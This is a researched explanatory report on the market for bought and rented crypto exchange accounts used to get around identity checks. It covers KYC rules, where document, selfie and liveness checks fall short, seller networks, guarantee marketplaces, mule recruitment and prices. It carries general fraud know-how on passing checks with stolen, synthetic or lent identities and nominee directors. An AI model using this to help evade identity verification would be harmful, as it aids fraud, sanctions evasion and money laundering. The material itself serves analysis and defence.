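# Bought and Rented Exchange Accounts as a Way Around Identity Checks

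## What does identity verification at an exchange prove?

Bought and rented exchange accounts are cryptocurrency exchange accounts that one person opens in their own name and someone else uses. People trade them because most large exchanges admit only customers whose identity they have checked. Someone who cannot pass the check, or who wants no record of their name, has a reason to find a person who will pass it for them. The usual customers are fraudsters and people under sanctions. A newer question is whether an AI system that trades without human direction could get in the same way. The answer depends largely on what the identity check establishes, which is less than most people would take "verified account" to mean.

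### Two kinds of exchange

A centralised exchange is a company that holds its customers' assets and matches their trades. Customers deposit money or cryptocurrency, and the company credits their accounts and records their trades on its own books. Because it holds the assets, it can freeze an account or refuse a withdrawal. It usually also has a link to the banking system, so customers can turn cryptocurrency into dollars or euros.

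A decentralised exchange runs on smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out a trade automatically when a user sends them the right transaction. Users keep their assets in a wallet, software that holds the secret keys to those assets, and they need nobody's permission to start trading. There is usually no sign-up and no KYC ("know your customer"), a financial firm's duty to establish who its customers are, at sign-up and afterwards.

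That duty comes from an international standard. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, writes rules against money laundering and terrorist financing that countries then put into their own law. FATF (2012) set out these rules in *The FATF Recommendations*, last amended in June 2026. Under Recommendation 10, countries must require financial firms to identify their customers, verify each identity from reliable independent sources, identify anyone who owns or controls the customer or for whom the customer is acting, and keep monitoring the relationship. Recommendation 15 applies these duties to crypto. FATF extended it to "virtual assets" in October 2018 and added a detailed interpretive note in June 2019. It covers businesses that, on a customer's behalf, exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money or another cryptocurrency, transfer it or keep it safe. A centralised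 exchange typically does all of these.

Decentralised exchanges fit the scheme badly. FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026) sorts such services by who controls them: identifiable people, people whom nobody can readily identify, or nobody. The standard excludes services that nobody controls and never applies to software as such. Even where it applies, countries have barely begun to enforce it. In FATF's *Targeted Update on Implementation of the FATF Standards* for the crypto sector (2026), 142 jurisdictions answered on this point. Four required decentralised services to get a licence or register, and two had licensed or registered any.

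A person who only wants to swap one token for another can often do it without proving their identity. People still pay for verified accounts partly because decentralised finance is a small part of the market. Users had about $86.6 billion deposited in it in May 2026, roughly 85% more than three years earlier, but FATF cites estimates that link only 4–6% of the crypto market to it. (Deposits understate decentralised exchanges in particular, which hold little and trade a lot.) Another reason is that moving money from crypto into the banking system largely requires going through companies that check identity. PYMNTS's *FATF Warns ‘DeFi’ Label Is Leaving Centralized Platforms Outside AML Rules* reports that FATF wants regulators to concentrate on such "choke points" when nobody controls the software. FATF also wants regulators to require or encourage decentralised projects to build proof of KYC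 into their code or user interfaces, which would shrink the part of the market open to anyone.

Centralised exchanges also vary in strictness. By April 2026, FATF had assessed 149 jurisdictions against Recommendation 15 and found one compliant, 51 largely compliant, 64 partially compliant and 33 non-compliant. It also found that some exchanges serving customers from abroad deliberately lower their KYC requirements, and that some advise users to give false information. A verified account at one exchange may therefore have undergone far less checking than one at another.

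### The check, step by step

The European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, published on EUR-Lex, sets out the duty in detail and applies from 10 July 2027. Until then, exchanges are subject to the member states' own laws, which are based on an older directive and also require continuing checks. A typical sign-up follows much the same order under both sets of rules.

Identity verification begins with a form. Article 22 of the regulation requires the applicant's full names and surnames, place and date of birth, nationality and usual address, plus national identification and tax numbers where they exist. Where necessary, Article 25 also requires the purpose of the account, the amount the customer expects to put through it and the source of the money. A completed form proves that the applicant knows some facts about a person, but not that the applicant is that person.

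Next the applicant photographs a passport or identity card. The exchange, or a specialist firm working for it, looks for signs of forgery and compares the printed details with the form. (The regulation also accepts electronic identities that meet EU assurance standards.) A good result means the document is probably genuine and the person it describes exists, but a thief with somebody else's genuine passport gets the same result.

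Exchanges ask for a selfie to catch applicants who use stolen documents. Software compares the applicant's face with the portrait in the document and scores their similarity. Because photographs of other people are easy to obtain, the exchange adds a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. Some checks require the applicant to turn their head or follow a moving point, while others only analyse the image for traces of a screen, a print or a mask. Fraudsters attack both kinds by showing the camera something fake or by feeding the software a video that no camera recorded. Generated video makes this problem worse. FATF describes deepfake interviews in recruitment scams and urges supervisors to take account of controls against deepfakes and synthetic identities. Even a liveness check that never failed would show only that the person in the document sat in front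 of the camera, not whether they were opening the account for someone else.

Sanctions screening has a similar weakness. The exchange compares the customer's details with official lists of people and companies that governments have cut off from financial services. It has to repeat the comparison regularly, and the regulation requires financial institutions to run it again whenever a government adds a name. But the exchange checks the name on the application. If a sanctioned person trades through a neighbour's account, the exchange finds no match because the neighbour is not on any list.

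What an account can do usually depends on which checks the customer has completed. Many exchanges allow little or nothing after the form alone, more after the document and selfie, and more again after proof of address or of the source of funds. EU rules generally require a firm to verify a customer before opening an account. A firm may open the account earlier if it allows no transactions until verification is complete. In low-risk cases it may postpone verification for up to 60 days, but it must have procedures for that period, such as caps on the amount or number of transactions.

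The regulation requires firms to keep checking customers after sign-up. Under Article 26 in the EUR-Lex text, they must monitor transactions throughout the relationship and assess whether these fit what they know about the customer. They must also update customer information at least every year for higher-risk customers and at least every five years for others, and review it sooner if circumstances change. If a firm cannot complete the required checks, Article 21 requires it to end the relationship and consider reporting the customer. AMLA (2026), the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, put draft guidelines on these requirements out for consultation from June to September 2026, and describes the aim as "a clear and current understanding" of the relationship. The draft provides for both periodic reviews and reviews triggered by specific events, according to Regulation Tomorrow, a website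 on financial regulation.

Article 26 allows up to five years between updates for an ordinary customer, and it requires updates to "documents, data or information", not a new selfie each time. An exchange may still choose to repeat the identity check after the account is open (re-verification). If it does only the legal minimum, there are long periods in which only the pattern of transactions could reveal a change of user. Sometimes that pattern should be enough to reveal one. FATF reports that offshore exchanges have posed as retail users to open accounts at licensed exchanges, then traded far more than a retail user would.

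### Companies

When the customer is a company, the exchange's duty to verify identity is called "know your business" (KYB) and includes checking who owns and controls the company. The exchange collects the company's name and legal form, its registered address and country of creation, its registration and tax numbers where available, and the names of its legal representatives. Anyone who acts for the company at the exchange has to prove their own identity and their authority to act.

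Finding the beneficial owner is harder. This is the person who actually owns or controls the company, perhaps through several other companies. The regulation requires the exchange to work out the ownership structure and consult official registers of owners. If its findings disagree with a register, it must normally report the discrepancy within 14 days and say who it believes the real owners and any nominees are.

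A nominee director is a company's registered director who acts for an undisclosed person. FATF added definitions of the nominee and the "nominator" behind them in March 2022, and Article 22 of the EU regulation requires exchanges to record which directors are nominees. An exchange may still miss nominees who hide their role. If it has exhausted its means of identifying the company's owners and found none, or doubts the owners it has found, it must record that and verify the company's senior managers instead. The exchange may then have only the director's face on file, and a hidden owner could have chosen that director as a nominee.

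### What the check leaves open

A successful check on an individual is evidence that the document is genuine, that the person in it exists, that their face matches the selfie, and that a live person took the selfie during the application. It doesn't show who controls the account afterwards. From then on, the exchange recognises its customer mainly by a password, a phone or a code, and the customer can give all of these to someone else, even on the same day.

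Article 20 of the EU rules requires an exchange to identify any other person on whose behalf or for whose benefit a customer is trading. The exchange should therefore have the renter of an account on file as well as its owner. But it learns that there is a renter only if someone tells it or if something about the account's use looks wrong.

### Five ways to trade under another name

Very different arrangements for using an exchange account can look alike from outside. In June 2025, Spain's Guardia Civil broke up an investment fraud network in what it called Operation Borrelli. The network had allegedly laundered about €460 million from more than 5,000 victims, partly, according to FATF, through exchange accounts "held under different names". That phrase could describe names that were stolen, invented, rented or hidden behind a company, and the difference matters a great deal. In a hypothetical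 case, Maria has a passport and a clean record, Leo wants to trade without his name on the account, and the exchange's document check catches every forgery.

Leo might hijack an account that Maria opened last year and uses herself, by tricking her into revealing her login and then locking her out. Even a perfect document check would not prevent this, because Maria opened the account with her own genuine document. But as the victim, Maria will complain to the exchange, and Leo will fail if the exchange asks for a new selfie.

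A fraudster might instead open a new account with a victim's stolen data. If a leaked database has given him only the victim's name, birth date and address, he also needs a forged passport, and a perfect document check would stop him. If he has stolen the victim's real passport, he passes the document check, and the face comparison and liveness check have to stop him.

Leo can also invent a person. A synthetic identity is wholly or partly made up, such as a real tax number combined with a false name and a computer-generated portrait. A perfect document check works best against this method, because an invented person has no genuine passport unless Leo has deceived the authority that issues them.

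Maria can also sell or rent Leo an account. She signs up in her own name, shows her own passport, turns her head for the camera and gives him the login. Investigators would call her an identity mule, a person who lends or sells their identity so that someone else can hold an account in their name. Every claim the exchange checks is true, so even perfect document and liveness checks would correctly pass her. Nobody complains, because nobody has lost anything. If the exchange later asks for another selfie, Maria can take one if she is renting out the account, but Leo may be unable to reach her if she sold it outright.

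Last, Leo can use a company. He pays Maria to be its registered director, and the company opens an account. The company exists, its papers are in order, and Maria really is the director, so the account passes a document check. To stop Leo, the exchange would have to find out who tells Maria what to sign, which no passport shows.

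## How does the market for verified accounts work?

Most people who want an account in someone else's name don't know anyone who would provide one, so they turn to sellers. Producers open or obtain accounts, resellers find buyers, and a third party often holds the payment until the buyer can log in. Outsiders know about this trade from advertisements, a few conversations with sellers and a handful of purchases. This evidence gives a fairly good picture of how the trade works, but it is a poor basis for estimating its size.

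### Producers and resellers

The fullest description of the supply side is *For $200, You Can Trade Crypto With a Fake ID* (2021), a five-year-old article from the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk. Its journalists read forums and groups on the messaging app Telegram, interviewed one seller and reviewed a sample of accounts from several vendors. They found hijacked accounts for sale, as well as accounts opened with stolen or invented data and accounts that people like Maria had registered and handed over. A buyer may not learn that an account was hijacked until its real owner complains.

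The seller CoinDesk interviewed claimed to have employees and "departments" and to produce 1,500 to 2,000 "synthetic verified accounts" a month. The seller said competitors either ran tiny operations or sold the accounts of real people who had fallen on hard times or been tricked. If every account sold at the prices in CoinDesk's sample, monthly revenue would be roughly $255,000 to $500,000. However, the output figure comes only from the seller, who had good reason to exaggerate to a journalist.

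The accounts in the sample may have come from other vendors, but the named holders appeared to be real residents of the United States and the European Union. CoinDesk searched public databases and found four people whose names, birth years and cities matched the account details, two of whom also had matching street addresses. None of the companies would confirm that the accounts were genuine. Binance US said it believed one was "a fake account" but did not explain whether it meant that the account was fraudulent or that it did not exist.

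Producers have to hire people when an account requires a live video check. On the same forums, CoinDesk found vendors looking for people to pass these checks and people looking for the work, at a few dollars a time. Some vendors only introduced the two groups to each other. An analyst at ZeroFox, a cybersecurity firm, described a group that had recruited workers through an ordinary freelance job site and given them exact instructions. The analyst said the group had created and sold thousands of verified accounts on a single platform. This is some evidence of bulk production beyond the seller's boast, but it also comes from one person, whose firm sells protection against such fraud.

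Some customers order an account to specification and supply the personal data themselves. Others pay only to have the identity check completed. In *How Consumers and Fraudsters Get Around KYC Verification*, written for the fraud-detection company Sift, Allen says that professional scammers still offer to complete KYC for a customer, using their own ID and face or a third person's.

Accounts can also pass through several people before they reach a user. ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, described such a chain for accounts at CoinList, a platform that sells newly issued tokens to the public. One person completed the identity check, an intermediary passed the account on, and a final seller dealt with the buyer. Other people in the business supplied identity data or maintained finished accounts. The final seller may never have met the person who completed the identity check. If the exchange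 later requires a new selfie, the buyer depends on the intermediary still being able to find that person.

### What changes hands

*We bought a verified bank account online. Financial institutions should be terrified* (Indra, 2025) describes what Resistant AI, which sells document-fraud detection, received when it bought accounts. The package usually included the login, access to the linked email account and any other connected profiles, and copies of the documents the producer had used at sign-up. CoinDesk's sample was similar, with dates of birth and street addresses, Social Security numbers for the American holders, and in some cases an email account.

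The paperwork sold with an account lets the buyer answer questions about the person he is pretending to be, but it doesn't let him appear on camera as that person. A seller who keeps copies of the documents, or who is the named holder, may also be better placed than the buyer to convince the exchange that the account is theirs.

Packages for company accounts include more services. Indra found sellers who offered to form the company, provide a registered address and an identity to go with it, and sometimes build a website to make the business seem to have customers.

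### Why buyers and sellers distrust each other

Neither party to a sale can sue the other or go to the police. The buyer fears that the seller will take the money and disappear, or hand over a login that stops working the next day. The seller fears that the buyer will not pay the rest of the price after getting the login.

Resistant AI's purchase raised most of these worries in one afternoon. The researchers chose a seller who looked ordinary, was active in three of the Telegram channels they were watching, and specialised in American and British business accounts at digital banks. The seller suggested escrow, in which an intermediary holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive, but the researchers preferred to deal directly and agreed to pay half in advance. The seller then stopped replying and, after some prompting, sent a photograph of a traffic jam as an excuse. The handover began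 about three hours after the first payment.

The login worked, and the seller was now the impatient one. The researchers paid the second half of the price to see the documents, which were a director's identity card, a company certificate, and tax and social security papers. All of them were forged, and the company was not in the business register where it should have appeared.

Some financial institutions had argued that such offers were merely a way to rob would-be fraudsters. The purchase shows that this is not always true. Indra concludes that "at least some (if not most)" of the offers are real, but one successful purchase supports only "at least some". The account was also a bank or payment account, not one at a cryptocurrency exchange. Indra reports logging in, but does not report moving money or say how long the account survived. The platform had also failed to notice a nonexistent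 company. Better document checks, of the sort Resistant AI sells, might have caught that but would not have stopped Maria.

Distrust also affects where people trade. Resistant AI found 100 websites selling accounts, with about 3,000 products listed in total. It found far more offers on Telegram, even though a website can take orders automatically. Indra says this is because buyers want to talk to someone before risking a few hundred dollars, and many purchases that begin on a website end up in a chat anyway.

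Taking payment through a website is not hard, however. Krebs (2024), in *How Cryptocurrency Turns to Cash in Russian Banks*, reported on an investigation by blockchain analyst Richard Sanders, who signed up with 122 cybercrime services, including sites that sold financial, email and social media accounts, and traced their customers' payments. One payment processor registered in Canada served dozens of Russian exchanges and cybercrime sites, at least one of which sold financial accounts. Such a processor lets sellers collect cryptocurrency, but buyers still have no one to turn to if an account never arrives.

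Other criminal trades face the same difficulty. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) studies five years of trade in tools that hide malicious software from antivirus programs, on a Russian-language forum that charged $200 for entry. It emphasizes escrow, sellers' deposits and "guarantors" as the arrangements that let anonymous people do business. Chinese-language criminals have built an industry around providing the same arrangements.

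### Guarantee marketplaces

A guarantee marketplace is a market on a messaging app whose operator holds the buyer's payment until the seller delivers. The first large one, Huione Guarantee, opened on Telegram in 2021. *Evolution of Chinese-Language Guarantee Telegram Marketplaces*, by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, attributes the model's appeal to bad experiences elsewhere. Criminal groups had cheated one another or broken agreements, and dark-web markets had shut down, sometimes perhaps with their customers' money.

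The analysts examined one marketplace that had probably opened in December 2024. To trade there, a vendor pays a deposit in USDT, a cryptocurrency designed to stay worth one dollar. The marketplace then opens a numbered public group for the vendor and displays the size of the deposit next to the number, so that customers can see how much the vendor stands to lose. A member of the marketplace's staff runs the group. The marketplace holds the customer's payment until the work is complete, and other staff arbitrate disputes. There is also a service for confirming that a group is genuine, because impostors set up false ones.

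In *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a commentary for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, Tom Robinson explains that a marketplace can use the deposit to compensate customers whose orders fail. The deposits are modest. The group that Recorded Future followed most closely, which organised shopping trips with stolen payment details and did not sell accounts, began with 485 USDT and later had 1,000. Its leader said the deposit would grow with the value of the business. Another group had deposited 2,000 USDT. At Resistant AI's average price, a deposit of $1,000 would cover fewer than three accounts, so bulk buyers must rely mainly on the marketplace's control of the payment for protection.

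Verified accounts are one product among many. Recorded Future found that the marketplace it studied sells KYC-bypass services alongside compromised social media and shopping accounts, SIM cards, personal data, malicious software and money laundering. A fraudster can buy a victim's data and a way to collect the victim's money in the same place.

Researchers disagree on whether vendors keep to one marketplace at a time. IntelFusions' *Fraud vendor buys 100 Telegram names to stay untraceable* (2026) summarises a Recorded Future profile of one phishing and laundering vendor. According to the profile, the marketplaces require vendors to do so, and this vendor stopped trading on one before opening on another. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, found that most vendors advertise on several platforms. Perhaps the marketplaces enforce the rule unevenly. The disagreement matters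 when adding up advertisements across marketplaces, because a vendor on three of them would be counted three times.

Robinson and Recorded Future give transaction totals for these markets, but neither separates out verified accounts. The totals include everything sold there, from fake investment websites to the electrified shackles that scam compounds use on trafficked workers. Robinson puts Huione Guarantee's lifetime transactions at $31 billion or more, up to its closure in 2025. Tudou Guarantee, to which many of its merchants moved, handled another $14.6 billion before it closed in early 2026, though Recorded Future, citing the tracing firm Elliptic, puts Tudou's total at $12 billion. A surviving rival handles about $35 million a day.

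### Which laundering services rent accounts?

A January 2026 Chainalysis study, republished by Asia Times, sorts Chinese-language money laundering services into six kinds, two of which depend on other people's accounts. Together, the six took in $16.1 billion in 2025, about a fifth of the known laundering that Chainalysis could trace on blockchains.

| Service | What it does | Other people's accounts? |
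|---|---|---|
| "Running point" brokers | Recruit people to receive and forward money | Yes: bank accounts, digital wallets and deposit addresses at exchanges |
| Money mule "motorcades" | Pass money through many accounts and wallets to hide its origin | Yes, as part of the laundering service |
| Informal trading desks | Exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money without KYC | Not a defining feature |
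| "Black U" sellers | Sell cryptocurrency from hacks and scams, sometimes 10–20% below the usual rate | Not a defining feature |
| Gambling services | Move money through bets, some with fixed results | Not a defining feature |
| Money movement services | Mix funds or swap one cryptocurrency for another | Not a defining feature |

Running point brokers are the closest thing to a rental market in exchange accounts. They advertise for people willing to rent out what Chainalysis calls their "financial identities", and they often route the money to exchange accounts that are probably in a mule's name. A mule is a person who receives and passes on money for someone else, knowingly or not. Teams of mules, called motorcades, then move the money through many accounts so that investigators lose the trail.

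Rental in this sense differs from Leo's arrangement with Maria. Chainalysis describes both services as mostly manual, with recruits processing the payments themselves, in real time, through their own bank accounts or wallets. The customer gets money moved and may never see a login. This is useful for laundering because the named holder is still available if the exchange asks for a selfie. It is useless to a customer who wants to place trades, because that requires control of the account. Much of what looks like account rental is therefore a different product from the login packages that CoinDesk and Resistant AI examined.

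The $16.1 billion is the amount that flowed into wallets Chainalysis has tied to these services, and 1,799 of those wallets were active in 2025. Chainalysis calls the total a lower bound and excludes the guarantee marketplaces. The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto* reasonably reports the total, and the daily average of $44 million, as an amount laundered. But brokers send money on to other laundering services, so the total may count the same dollar more than once. The study's text does not divide the annual total among the six, but it gives the time each took to reach its first $1 billion, which was 843 days for running point brokers and 236 for Black U sellers. Account rental is clearly part of a large business, but its share is unknown.

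### What an account costs

Published prices go back to 2021, when the accounts in CoinDesk's sample cost $170 to $250 each, payable in bitcoin. ZeroFox gave a range of $50 to $300 at the time and thought competition among sellers had pushed prices down.

For the next two years the usual source was a price list by Privacy Affairs, a data-security publisher. Protos' *Verified Kraken and Binance accounts going cheap on the dark web* reported the 2023 edition, in which a verified Kraken account cost $1,170 and a Binance one $410. A year earlier they had cost $260 and $250. The cheapest account on the 2023 list cost $20 and had the lowest level of verification at Paxful, a peer-to-peer trading site. The Kraken price more than quadrupled, which could be due to tighter checks at the exchange or to a single seller asking a high price. These lists are too old to be a guide to present prices.

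*Following the digital trail*, an article on the security company Kaspersky's website Securelist, gives more recent dark-web prices, from 2025. Accounts at "crypto platforms" cost $60 to $400 and averaged $105. The article is about what happens to data after a phishing attack, in which a fake website tricks people into typing in their passwords. The traders it describes "verify" an account by testing that the password still works. Many of these accounts will have passed KYC when their owners opened them, but the owners are victims who may want them back, which may be one reason the accounts are cheaper than purpose-made ones.

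| Year | Source | What the price covers | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | CoinDesk | Sample of exchange and payment accounts | $170–$250 |
| 2021 | ZeroFox, quoted by CoinDesk | Advertised exchange and payment accounts | $50–$300 |
| 2022 | Protos | Binance; Kraken | $250; $260 |
| 2023 | Protos | Binance; Kraken | $410; $1,170 |
| 2025 | Securelist | Crypto-platform accounts on dark-web forums | $60–$400, average $105 |
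| 2025 | Indra | Verified accounts of many kinds | Average about $350 |

These prices are not comparable enough to show a trend. Resistant AI's $350 covers accounts at companies in many industries, but it may mostly reflect banking, since Kaspersky's average for bank accounts is also $350. Every price in the table except CoinDesk's sample is an asking price or may be one, and Resistant AI's opening exchange with a seller was partly a negotiation. Still, in most of the sources, an ordinary account is priced between several tens and several hundreds of dollars.

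The latest survey adds little on exchange accounts. *SecuritySnack* (2026), published in August by the internet-domain intelligence firm DomainTools, examines websites that claim to sell accounts. Its main survey describes eleven shops, nearly all of which deal in email, social media, advertising or cloud-computing accounts. Only two also advertise cryptocurrency accounts, and the survey records no prices for them. The researchers described what the sites displayed and reported no test purchases, so a shop's claim of tens of thousands of completed orders is unverified.

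DomainTools found that age raises the price. One shop asked $9 for a new account on X and $20 for an old one, because platforms are more suspicious of new accounts. The survey also shows how ordinary the retail side has become, with customer reviews, bulk discounts and, at some shops, an interface that lets software place orders.

### From offers to sales

Estimates of the trade's size depend heavily on where researchers look. CertiK, a blockchain security company, started with about 300 addresses of dark-web markets, which can be reached only with special software such as the Tor browser. Of the 182 addresses that had the right number of characters, 80 worked. Twelve of those working markets advertised verified exchange accounts or similar services at money-transfer firms such as PayPal.

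CertiK presents this as 4% of markets, but that figure counts every address on the list, including those nobody could open. Among the markets that worked, the share was 15%. Even so, little was on sale. The three busiest markets had at least ten advertisements each, and around half of those had broken links and looked like reposts. CertiK found six seller names but counted them as four sellers because some of the text was identical word for word. Only one of the four had a substantial record, with more than 100 sales and 37 reviews. CertiK concluded that the dark-web trade was too small to matter much and that the real activity was probably on Telegram and Discord, another messaging platform.

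Resistant AI's counts fit that guess. In one month it collected more than 150,000 account offers from over 120,000 unique messages in 55 Telegram channels. More than 9,000 users were active in those channels, and the offers named over 3,000 companies. ZeroFox reported similar abundance in 2021, with more than a million posts on forums and Telegram in twelve months.

Monthly sales cannot be estimated by multiplying 150,000 offers by the average price of $350, which gives $52.5 million. That calculation assumes that every offer is for a different, real account that sells once at the average price. A seller who advertises the same stock every day produces thirty offers a month. Counting only unique messages presumably removes exact copies, but it would still count reworded advertisements and resellers' offers of other people's accounts. Some sellers have no accounts to sell. One advertisement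 can also represent a hundred accounts, so the number of accounts sold could exceed the number of offers.

Total asking prices can be misleading, as research on the related market for social media accounts shows. In *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024) collected 38,253 listings from 11 public marketplaces between February and June 2024. The asking prices added up to more than $64 million, an average of about $1,670 per listing, but the median was only $157. A minority of very expensive listings raised the average, and nobody knows how many of those sold. Beluri and colleagues could see what the accounts posted in the 11,457 listings that linked to a visible profile. Outsiders can't check exchange accounts this way because they have no public profiles.

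Laundering totals aren't a reliable guide to the size of the market either, because no published source gives the amount laundered through each account. As a hypothetical example, suppose an account costs $350 and a launderer moves $100,000 through it before the exchange closes it. Laundering $1 billion would then take 10,000 accounts, sold for a total of $3.5 million. If each account handled $10,000, it would take 100,000 accounts.

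Exchanges could provide better figures, because they know how many accounts they have closed for being used by someone else, although not how many they have missed. When CoinDesk asked several of them about the trade in 2021, Kraken and Coinbase said they had staff watching criminal forums, and Coinbase declined to describe its countermeasures in case that helped fraudsters. The payment company Wirex did give figures. Over about four months, it and ZeroFox monitored nearly 400,000 links, accounts and posts, and acted against just over 1,500. The monitoring also covered people impersonating the company, so these figures don't measure account sales, but they do suggest that a raw count can be far higher than the number of cases worth acting on.

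### Buyers from excluded countries

Most studies treat the buyer as a criminal, and a ZeroFox analyst told CoinDesk that criminals were the target market. These buyers treat accounts as disposable: "if you lose one account you just buy another one." Some people, though, buy an account because the exchange won't accept customers from where they live.

ChainCatcher's story about CoinList is an example. The platform did not admit residents of mainland China, and Chinese citizens could register only with formal proof that they lived abroad. Early access to new tokens had been profitable in a rising market, so a group of semi-professional investors in China bought overseas accounts to take part like any other customer. Purchases were limited and depended partly on luck, so having more accounts also gave them more chances in each sale.

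CoinDesk reported the same demand in 2021, when China was driving cryptocurrency businesses out. An investor in the sector called the market for verified accounts among Chinese users "vibrant", and the seller CoinDesk interviewed had also noticed the new customers. An executive at the exchange EXMO said it had caught users with false identity data who explained that they lived in places under international sanctions, including North Korea and the separatist-held part of Donetsk in Ukraine. EXMO blocked them. An exchange cannot easily tell an ordinary saver in such a place from someone working for the government there, and sanctions law may forbid it to serve either.

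Allen's team at Sift found further reasons for avoiding identity checks on open consumer forums. Some people objected on principle to showing identification, others were too young to trade legally, and others wanted to avoid tax. These users were swapping various workarounds, and Allen does not report how many bought accounts.

The distrust between buyer and seller matters more to an investor than to a fraudster. A fraudster who moves stolen money out within the hour risks little more than the price of the account. An investor who keeps tokens in the account for months also risks losing them, because the account is in another person's name and the seller may still have the identity documents.

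## Who lends or sells an identity, and on what terms?

A verified account is in a real person's name unless the producer invented the holder. That person may have sold the account, misunderstood what they were agreeing to, or never heard of it. How much they know affects what they earn and what they can later do to the buyer.

### People who know they are handing over an account

The clearest case involving exchange accounts comes from Singapore. In May 2025 the police worked with StraitsX, a licensed payment company, to find cryptocurrency accounts that criminals were using to launder money from scams. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Investigate 49 Persons In Island-Wide Enforcement Operation Targeting Money Laundering Activities* (2025), the 49 suspects were aged 18 to 58. They had allegedly opened accounts and given them up, or handed over their credentials for Singpass,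 the national digital identity. They received S$400 to S$3,000 (roughly US$300 to US$2,300). Strangers guided them, usually over Telegram or WhatsApp, and told them to send screenshots, personal details and account access.

The 49 are suspects who have not been convicted, and the police do not report what these people thought the accounts were for. Still, they are identity mules in the same sense as Maria, because anyone who opens an account on a stranger's instructions and hands over the login for money knows that somebody else will use it.

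Selling a digital identity can do more damage than selling a single exchange account, because the seller may end up with accounts at several companies they have never dealt with. In July 2025 Singapore's police investigated another 15 people for allegedly giving up their Singpass credentials, and arrested six of them. The Singapore Police Force's *15 Persons Investigated For Their Suspected Involvement In Relinquishing Singpass Credentials* (2025) alleges that others used the credentials to open bank accounts, which were later used in scams.

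Users of the Russian-language forums that CoinDesk read in 2021 called someone who lends their identity a "drop". One user told a newcomer that "only your face is needed" for the job.

### People who know only part of it

ZeroFox's analyst told CoinDesk about freelancers who completed identity checks for a few dollars, and they probably belong here. Their instructions included which ID to use. That should have made them suspicious, but nobody has reported what they believed they were doing.

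Court cases about other kinds of identity lending give more evidence of what the lenders knew. Fortune covered a Maryland man who got software jobs and let someone else do the work. According to the US Justice Department, he told an FBI agent that a contact from a mobile game had said he could "legally" make money this way. Investigators believe the contact was North Korean. The man knew that another person would be using his credentials but says he was misled about whether that was allowed, which a suspect has good reason to tell the FBI.

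A person's knowledge of the scheme can also change. *Former Department of Defense Employee Pleads Guilty to Laundering Millions of Dollars*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, describes a man who fell victim to a romance fraud in late 2022, became a money mule for scammers based in Nigeria, and pleaded guilty to laundering millions of dollars in fraud proceeds. The Australian Federal Police's *Stop cashing in for crooks* lists romance scams among the usual ways of recruiting mules. The scammer builds a relationship online, then asks the victim to forward money through their own bank account. Other recruiters offer people a job or threaten them with arrest unless they move money.

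### People who are deceived or impersonated

Criminals can use sham jobs to recruit thousands of people. In October 2026 Oleg Korniev, a principal of an organisation called Your Mule Cashout, pleaded guilty in a US federal court. Reddick (2026), in *Leader of vast money mule operation that laundered cybercriminal proceeds pleads guilty*, reports that the organisation used more than 15,000 unwitting mules in the United States, Germany, Italy, Britain and Australia. The scheme ran from 2007 to 2014 and used bank accounts, not exchange accounts.

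The organisation set up websites for fake companies and advertised jobs on them. Applicants took an employment test, received a contract, went through the company's policies and entered their bank details on its website. They believed their job was to receive money and forward it to the accounts of legitimate companies abroad. The money came from hackers who had broken into 750 American bank accounts. Most of it went by wire transfer to Eastern Europe, where other recruits collected it and passed it back to the organisation for a cut.

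Korniev's organisation laundered at least $10 million for the hackers. That averages less than $700 for each of the 15,000 recruits, so either many of them moved little or nothing, or the $10 million is only part of what they moved. The recruits were money mules, not identity mules, because they kept control of their own accounts and made the transfers themselves. But the method would work equally well for exchange accounts, because a new employee who has signed a contract and passed a test may not find it strange when the employer asks for one more account.

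A sham employer can also open accounts in an applicant's name without the applicant knowing. In a separate warning about job scams, the Australian Federal Police describe criminals who ask applicants for passport details and tax file numbers, then use them to open bank accounts.

The named holders in CoinDesk's sample of exchange and payment accounts were probably in this position. The reporters couldn't reach them by phone, email or social media, so they mailed letters to warn them. The email addresses on the accounts didn't match the holders' names, and all but one of the phone numbers were virtual. A warning from an exchange about one of these accounts would probably have reached the seller or the buyer, not the person named.

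### What the mule earns

The people whose identities are used often receive a small part of an account's price. In the forum posts that CoinDesk quoted in 2021, one live verification paid about $7 to $28, while finished accounts in its sample sold for $170 to $250. At those prices, the person in front of the camera would have received between 3% and 16% of the sale price. The comparison is rough because the posts and the accounts came from different vendors, and vendors had other costs, such as personal data and failed attempts.

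The Free Press Journal's *Four Held In Indore For Buying And Selling Bank Accounts* (September 2026) describes how, according to police, one bank account in Indore, India, was sold three times. A man opened the account at an acquaintance's request and said he handed over the passbook, cheque book and card for ₹2,000 (less than $30). The acquaintance sold the account for ₹5,000, and the next buyer sold it for ₹10,000. The account holder, who got a fifth of the final price, was among the four people arrested.

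In Thailand, a couple admitted in June 2026 to receiving 2,500 baht, less than $100, for each account they opened for a cryptocurrency investment scam, according to Thairath Online's *Cyber Police Arrest Couple for Operating Mule Accounts* (2026).

| Place and year | What the person provided | Pay | Resale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-language forums, 2021 (CoinDesk) | One live verification | $7–$28 | $170–$250 |
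| Australia, 2024 (Australian Federal Police) | Use of a bank account | A$200–A$500, typically with about 10% commission if any is paid | Unknown |
| Singapore, 2025 (Singapore Police Force) | Cryptocurrency account or Singpass credentials | S$400–S$3,000 | Unknown |
| Thailand, 2026 (Thairath Online) | Mule account | 2,500 baht | Unknown |
| India, 2026 (Free Press Journal) | Bank account with card and cheque book | ₹2,000 | ₹5,000, then ₹10,000 |

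Singapore is an exception to the pattern of badly paid mules. Even the lowest payment there was well above $105, Kaspersky's figure for the average dark-web price of a crypto-platform account in 2025. The launderers may have recruited the holders for their own use, so no reseller took a share. Singpass credentials may also be worth more than an exchange account because they can be used to open other accounts. The police figures do not separate the two.

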